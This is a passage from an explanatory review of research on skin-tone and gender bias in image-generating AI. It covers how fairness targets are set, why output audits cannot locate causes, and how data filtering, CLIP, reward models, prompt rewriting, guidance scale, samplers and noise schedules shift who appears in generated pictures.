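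Equal shares also depend on a choice of categories. An equal share for each of the ten Monk steps would put 40 per cent of people in steps 7 to 10, whereas an equal share for each of three bands, light (1–3), medium (4–6) and dark (7–10), would put only a third there.

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) propose that users state their target openly and then measure how far the output is from it. Their measure adds up the squared differences between actual and target shares, so 0 is a perfect match. If we group the six Fitzpatrick types into three pairs and aim for equal shares, GPT's pictures of "a person" in the neutral-prompt audit score 0.56 and Gemini's score 0.25. Gemini is closer to the target, but both sets of pictures contain almost no one from the darkest pair, which the scores alone do not show.

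Nizam and Davis also point out that official statistics usually record race or ethnicity rather than skin tone. A model could match the census proportions exactly and still depict everyone in each group with the lightest skin found in that group, so the census comparison cannot show whether Imagen's or Stable Diffusion's Black faces have a realistic range of tones. A suitable benchmark would require skin-tone measurements from the relevant population.

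Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of benchmark to the institutions that use their audit. For example, about 5 per cent of American lawyers are Black, but a school might reasonably want a higher share in its pictures of lawyers. None of these audits could use the training data as a benchmark, so they cannot show whether the models replicated or amplified bias in it.

### Why these audits cannot locate the cause

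If a system draws white people in 96 of every 100 pictures of "a person", there are several possible causes. White people may have made up 96 per cent of the people in training pictures with similar captions, and the model reproduced that share. The share may have been only 70 per cent, and the model exaggerated it during training. Or the original model may have drawn a varied group of people, and the vendor then tuned it towards pictures that raters liked, or added words to users' prompts before the model received them. The outputs would be the same in each case, so generating more images would give a more precise percentage but would not identify the cause.

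Balestri suggests that Gemini draws mostly women because Google overcorrected for a male bias in its data, and that GPT draws mostly men because it stays closer to unfiltered web pictures. Both explanations are possible, but the audit cannot test either. Access to the models' weights would not be enough to test them, because weights do not come with a list of the training pictures. Researchers who study open-weight models face the same limit.

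Comparing successive releases does not isolate the cause of a difference because, as Alvero and colleagues point out, a new release can change the training data, preference tuning, filtering and architecture all at once. They also compared faces from StyleGAN2, an older unconditional generator, with the FFHQ photographs. On their main automated measure of attractiveness, StyleGAN2's faces scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the photographs, while faces from the 27 newer systems scored an average of 1.25 standard deviations higher than the photographs. They caution that FFHQ does not represent the newer systems' training data. The result concerns attractiveness rather than skin tone, but it suggests that newer systems may depart further from face datasets than an older face generator did.

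Audits can identify the effect of a prompt's wording because researchers can change a few words while keeping the system the same. The income experiment did this, and its results are good evidence that the words "high income" and "low income" cause those systems to generate different skin tones. Finding the source of this association would require the training captions and images, or copies of the model saved before and after each stage of its development.

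## Experiments that change the output while the training data stay fixed

If the same trained model produces a different mix of people when only a setting or a component changes, the training data alone cannot determine the mix. The data still matter, because a setting acts on what the model has learned. Truncation is one such setting in GANs, and text-to-image systems have many more points at which the mix can change. Developers filter the pictures, attach a text encoder, tune the model towards images that people like and sometimes rewrite users' prompts. Whoever runs the model then chooses how strongly the prompt steers it and how many steps it takes to generate an image.

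Filtering and preference tuning change what a model trains on but leave the original collection of pictures unchanged. Most of the experiments below counted gender or perceived race, so they can show that a step changes who appears in the images, but not how much it changes skin tone.

### Filtering before training

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a side effect of removing violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model released in 2022. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data generated more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data generated almost only men.

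The filter had removed images of women more often than images of men. It reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and "man" by 6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. One likely reason is that some web collections contain many sexualised pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on the successor model, adds that the filter's classifier may itself have learned biases.

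These percentages seem too small to explain the result for chief executives. From 100 captions mentioning women and 100 mentioning men, the filter would have left 86 and 94, lowering women's share only from 50 to 47.8 per cent. Among pictures of business people, the filter may have removed those of women disproportionately, or a later step may have amplified a small change.

OpenAI corrected the shift by reweighting, which gives a picture more influence in training if the filter removed many others like it. In the example, each remaining picture of a woman would get a weight of 1.16 (1/0.86) and each remaining picture of a man a weight of 1.06 (1/0.94). These weights restore the original balance while the removed pictures stay out of the training data. The Decoder reports that the changes in word frequency shrank to about 1 per cent in either direction. OpenAI wanted only to stop the filtered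 model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, so the original majority of male chief executives remained.

LAION's CLIP-based filter could have had a similar effect on skin tone. *Who's in and who's out?* hypothesizes that such filtering disproportionately excludes pictures that don't fit stereotypes. If CLIP scored pictures of dark-skinned doctors slightly lower for the caption "a doctor", more of them would fall below the cutoff. The filtered dataset would then be more skewed than the web pages it came from.

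### Whom CLIP calls a person

Linguists call the default word or category unmarked, so "lion" is unmarked and "lioness" is marked. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested whether CLIP treats one race as the default in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*. They used 86,744 faces from FairFace, balanced by race, and had CLIP score how well each face matched "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race.

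CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than every racial label for 47.9 per cent of White faces, but for 5 per cent or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. It also represented White faces as less alike than Indian or Asian faces, with an average similarity of 0.573 compared with more than 0.62.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the test on three face datasets, comparing "a photo of a person" only with "a photo of a white person". The model matched the neutral label to 51 and 54 per cent of White faces in two of the datasets, but to only 33 per cent in the third. The default is therefore a tendency, and its strength depends on the photographs.

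Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, studied faces of mixed appearance. They took photographs from the Chicago Face Database and blended each Black, Asian or Latino face into a White one in 21 steps, producing 1,000 series for each pairing. At the halfway point, CLIP matched the blended face to the minority label more often than to "White" in four of the six pairings:

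| Blend with a White face | Women: share matched to the minority label | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 69.7% | 53.8% |
| Latina/Latino | 75.8% | No hypodescent found |
| Asian | 89.1% | No hypodescent found |

The results for men do not follow hypodescent, the rule that any minority ancestry outweighs White ancestry. Earlier psychological research cited by Wolfe and colleagues had found stronger hypodescent for men than for women.

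Part of the effect may come from "White" being a default category in CLIP. In the series that blended Black and White men's faces, the score for "White" hardly changed and stayed close to the score for "person", while the score for "Black" varied with the mixture. Across all the pairings, scores for "person" correlated with those for "White" at 0.60 to 0.82, and with those for the other groups at 0.11 to 0.40. If "White" works almost like a generic word for a human being, a face with some visible minority features can match the more specific minority label better, even if CLIP contains no rule about ancestry.

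Both experiments also used CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not use, and a smaller version of CLIP than the one in v1.5. The findings make it plausible that Stable Diffusion receives an encoding of "a person" that is close to that of "a White person", but they do not measure the images it then generates. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes earlier research that bears more directly on skin tone, in which image generators steered by CLIP lightened the skin of Black people in the starting pictures when the prompt named a national identity.

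*LightFair* compares bias in the text encoder's representation of a prompt with bias in the images Stable Diffusion generates from it, and concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the denoising network amplifies it. Replacing the encoder with a less biased version made the images less biased. The replacement is better evidence of the encoder's role than the comparison, which relies on measurements from two different kinds of representation.

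Bias from the text encoder also comes from data, because CLIP learned its associations from a training corpus. OpenAI took most of the search terms for that corpus from English-language Wikipedia. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that the training data predict how biased encoders of this type are. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) examined 43 CLIP models and linked their biases about faces to dataset size and to how widely people share each bias. Stable Diffusion v1.5 can therefore inherit a skew from LAION, CLIP's unreleased corpus, or both.

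### Tuning towards preferred images

After the main training, developers often tune an image generator with a reward model, such as ImageReward, which scores images by how much people would like them. To examine what raises these scores, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, left the weights of three image generators unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which each picture starts.

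The researchers first searched for noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman in response to "A photo of a doctor". They then kept the prompt the same and changed the noise little by little to raise a reward model's score. With HPS as the reward model, 89.2 per cent of the pictures that had shown non-White people ended up showing people classified as White. The figure was 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP, which had not been trained on people's preferences. Pictures that had shown White people at the start almost always still did after the change.

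Some of this drift may be unrelated to the reward. Noise that makes a generator draw someone it rarely draws unprompted is unusual, so almost any adjustment could bring back a more typical picture. But the direction of the adjustment also mattered. When Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise to lower the score instead of raising it, non-White people remained non-White much more often. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest on average in sets of closely matched pictures, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest".

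In the noise experiment, CLIP labeled each generated face by race, matching it to the nearest group average in the Chicago Face Database. HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so adjusting a picture to raise its HPS score could change CLIP's label more than it changed the person's appearance. Human labels for the before-and-after pictures would show whether this happened.

Reward models differ in their biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, compares three reward models with a CLIP baseline. HPSv2.0 moved an average gender-bias score from −0.07 to 0.60, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore produced no statistically significant change. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* edited single features of celebrity portraits, including pale skin, and scored the results with the caption "a photo of a face". It found a bias towards attractive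 faces in PickScore, two versions of HPS and one other preference model, but not in CLIP or LAION's aesthetic scorer, neither of which was trained on such preferences. It also warns that some edits may look better than others because the editing program was trained on more examples of them.

### Rewriting the prompt

Some systems change the user's words before the image model receives them. In OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system, for example, ChatGPT writes the prompts. Suppose an image model always draws light skin for "a person" and dark skin for "a Black person". If a hidden program adds "Black" to 30 per cent of neutral prompts, 30 per cent of the people drawn for those neutral prompts will have dark skin. The program sets that share, but the model can draw dark skin only because it learned to from its training data.

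*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) studies prompt rewriting separately from image generation. It uses the rewritten version of an English prompt that names no country as the default, and measures how much more the rewriter elaborates prompts that name one. If the rewriter adds traditional dress and ornament to one country's prompts but leaves the default plain, it can create a stereotype before the image is generated.

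Nizam and Davis make the intervention visible by dividing a fixed number of images among prompts for different groups in the proportions the user declares, so a target of 25 per cent for one group means 25 prompts out of 100. The images still need checking, because models often fail to produce the skin tone a prompt specifies.

Google's Gemini is the best-known case of such a correction going wrong. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after users shared historically inaccurate images, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The case shows that a vendor's choices can override the associations one would expect from historical photographs, but it doesn't prove that prompt rewriting was responsible,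 since "tuning" could mean new weights, rewritten prompts or both. Two years later, Balestri's neutral-prompt audit of a newer Gemini model found hardly any racial variety.

### How strongly the prompt steers

When a system amplifies the difference that a prompt makes, it usually does so by classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε(x_t, ∅) + w × [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here ε(x_t, c) is the noise the network predicts for the prompt c, ε(x_t, ∅) is its prediction for an empty prompt, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the formula gives the prediction for the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Common defaults are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

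In theory, guidance favours images in proportion to p(x) × p(c|x)^w, where p(x) is how common an image is without a prompt and p(c|x) is how well the prompt fits it. If the prompt fitted all light-skinned people equally well, and all dark-skinned people equally well, the odds of drawing light skin would be:

odds(w) = odds(∅) × [odds(c) / odds(∅)]^w

Suppose that without amplification a model draws light skin for 75 per cent of doctors. The effect of guidance then depends on what the model draws for an empty prompt:

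| Guidance scale | Light-skinned doctors if the empty prompt gives 60% light skin | If the empty prompt gives 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 61% |
| 3 | 92% | 46% |
| 5 | 98% | 19% |

Guidance amplifies the majority in the first case because doctors are lighter-skinned than the people the model draws by default, and reverses it in the second because they are darker-skinned. The training data are the same at every guidance scale. Real models depart from the idealised formula, and researchers have measured smaller changes than these.

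In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated images of people in 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales of 1 and 5. For four racial groups in Stable Diffusion 3, the equivalent figure was 20.2 points. Most of the change occurred at low scales, so going from 1 to 3 can matter much more than going from 7 to 9.

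Kim and colleagues also confirmed that the empty prompt affects gender balance. In FLUX.2, guidance exaggerated the real-world majority gender in 96.2 per cent of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6 per cent for mostly female ones. The empty prompt appeared to lean towards women, so guidance, which amplifies the difference from it, pushed pictures towards men. When they shifted the empty prompt's representation towards "male", the share of women at which guidance had no effect moved from 63 to 50 per cent, and the imbalance shrank. Their method, StayFair, makes this kind of adjustment separately for each prompt. It reduced the average variation in FLUX.2 from 15.9 to 8.4 points without retraining the model.

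Correcting a model at one guidance scale does not correct it at others. Kim and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion v1.5 after it was fine-tuned at a scale of 7.5 with the method of Shen and colleagues. The share of women in its images still varied by 19.3 percentage points across scales. Adding StayFair reduced that variation to 9.4 points.

*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to check many guidance scales. The researchers recorded how a "masculine" score changed while the model generated 1,000 images for each prompt and scale. They then trained a small network to predict the final score without generating the image, which was 19.4 times faster.

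For standard Stable Diffusion v1.5 at its worst guidance scale, the audit estimated that the average gender score for lawyers was 0.37 to 0.47 away from an even balance of 0.5, in the masculine direction. The gap for librarians was 0.41 to 0.51, in the feminine direction. The gap for scientists was 0.07 to 0.17, which was inconclusive because the permitted gap was 0.10. StayFair reduced the gap for lawyers to between 0.16 and 0.26 but helped librarians only slightly. Lawyers scored as strongly masculine and librarians as strongly feminine at every guidance scale, so guidance can shift a skew without being its only source.

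The prediction network's error reached 0.093 in some tests, almost as large as the permitted gap, so its result for scientists could easily have been the opposite. The scores also came from CLIP, whose text encoder is part of the model being audited.

These results complicate comparisons between models and their data. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification at one fixed guidance scale, so guidance may account for some of the amplification that remained after they matched captions to prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained unconditional models without guidance to exclude this influence, and found only small shifts from the training data. Wilson and colleagues used each Stable Diffusion version's default settings. If those defaults differed, some of the skin-tone differences between versions could come from settings instead of training.

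### How the sampler removes the noise

Sampler settings can also change the mix. *How I Met Your Bias* measures bias as the share of pictures that fit a known stereotype or association. One of its datasets consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version, 90 per cent of the digits had the background colour assigned to them, such as red for 0. A single model trained on this version matched digits and colours less often than the training data did when it used few sampling steps, and more often when it used many.

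With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion v2.1's pictures rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased, so the share of women fell by about three-quarters, from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. The margin of error is about 0.9 points even for the longest runs, which had only 673 usable pictures. An automatic score of image quality stopped improving early while the share of men continued to rise. Beyond that point, extra steps increased the bias without measurably improving quality.

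Some samplers add fresh noise between steps. In the digit experiments, this increased bias only at intermediate noise levels, when the model was presumably setting the background colour. The proposed explanation is that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common combination, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one. With few steps, numerical errors may push a picture off the common path early enough for a rarer combination to appear. The experiments are consistent with both explanations but don't test them directly.

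The definition of replication therefore has to include the sampler. *How I Met Your Bias* suggests that the distribution a model has truly learned is the one it would produce with a very large number of sampling steps. That is a sensible theoretical standard, but ordinary users see what the default settings produce. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) reduced gender, ethnicity and age bias in images of nurses, firefighters and chief executives by changing only the generation procedure, steering it away from regions associated with biased concepts.

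### Noise and the brightness of the whole picture

A technical fault in many diffusion models could affect skin lightness (L*) without changing who appears in the picture. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps Are Flawed*, found that common noise schedules, which set how much noise each training step adds, never quite reduce a picture to pure noise. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the noisiest training picture is:

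x_T = 0.068 × x₀ + 0.998 × ε

The 6.8 per cent of the original that remains is enough to reveal the picture's overall brightness. Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on a compressed picture with 64 × 64, or 4,096, positions. The random noise nearly cancels when averaged over all of them, leaving a typical error of 0.998/64, or 0.016. If the original is one unit brighter than average, the average of x_T rises by 0.068, more than four times that error. The network can therefore learn to estimate brightness from the average of its input.

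The model starts each new picture from pure noise, whose average is close to zero. It has learned to associate that average with medium brightness, so it tends to produce a picture of medium brightness even if the prompt describes a snowfield or a dark alley. Abdel Magid and colleagues also note that prompting alone often fails to produce extremely dark or bright backgrounds.

This constraint might affect measured skin tone, because a model that cannot make a whole picture dark may lighten the face or its surroundings. A version trained on the same pictures that handled brightness differently could produce a different average L*. This is a possible cause of the differences between Stable Diffusion versions, but nobody has tested it.

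The timing gives some reason for doubt, because the images from the unmarked prompt had already darkened in v2.1, before Podell and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL with offset noise, a partial remedy that shifts the brightness of the whole noisy picture during training. A proper test would be to fine-tune two copies of v1.5 on the same pictures, one with the original schedule and one with a corrected schedule, and measure skin and background in their output.

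### Three questions about cause

People who ask whether biased data cause biased images may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the data contain the bias, which can be answered by counting. In LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labeled as white more than half of the people to whom it assigned a race, but nobody has measured skin tone across the dataset.

Only an experiment that changes the training data can directly test whether doing so changes the output. Training face generators on three racial mixes and fine-tuning copies of Stable Diffusion on different skin tones both showed that it does, at least for the models and data tested.

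What share of the output's bias is due to the data? This may have no single answer, because causes can interact. Suppose a balanced outcome is 50 per cent light skin, and a model gives these results:

| Training data | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Skewed | 70% | 90% |

The skewed model with guidance is 40 points from balance. Balancing the data would remove all 40 points, which suggests that the data cause 100 per cent of the bias. Turning off guidance would remove 20 points, which suggests that guidance causes 50 per cent. These shares add up to 150 per cent because 20 of the points arise only when guidance amplifies the skew in the data, and both calculations count them. The shares are different when starting from the balanced model without guidance, where skewing the data alone adds 20 points, half of the total, and adding guidance alone adds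 none.

Kim and colleagues obtain parts that add up by choosing a reference scale, w_ref:

total bias = (share at w − share at w_ref) + (share at w_ref − target share)

The first part is guidance bias and the second is model bias. In the example, if the reference is no guidance, each accounts for 20 points. If the reference is the guidance scale in use, model bias accounts for all 40. The division helps show what changing the guidance scale would do, but model bias differs from data bias because it also includes the effects of the text encoder, the architecture and the training procedure.

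The answer also depends on what counts as data. LAION's web pages, the pictures that passed its filter, CLIP's corpus and the judgements used to train a reward model are all data, and a skew in one can strengthen or offset a skew in another. *How I Met Your Bias* acknowledges that some of its experiments changed one setting at a time and could have missed such interactions. To measure them for skin tone, researchers would have to train the same model on at least two mixes of skin tone and generate pictures from each version at several guidance scales.
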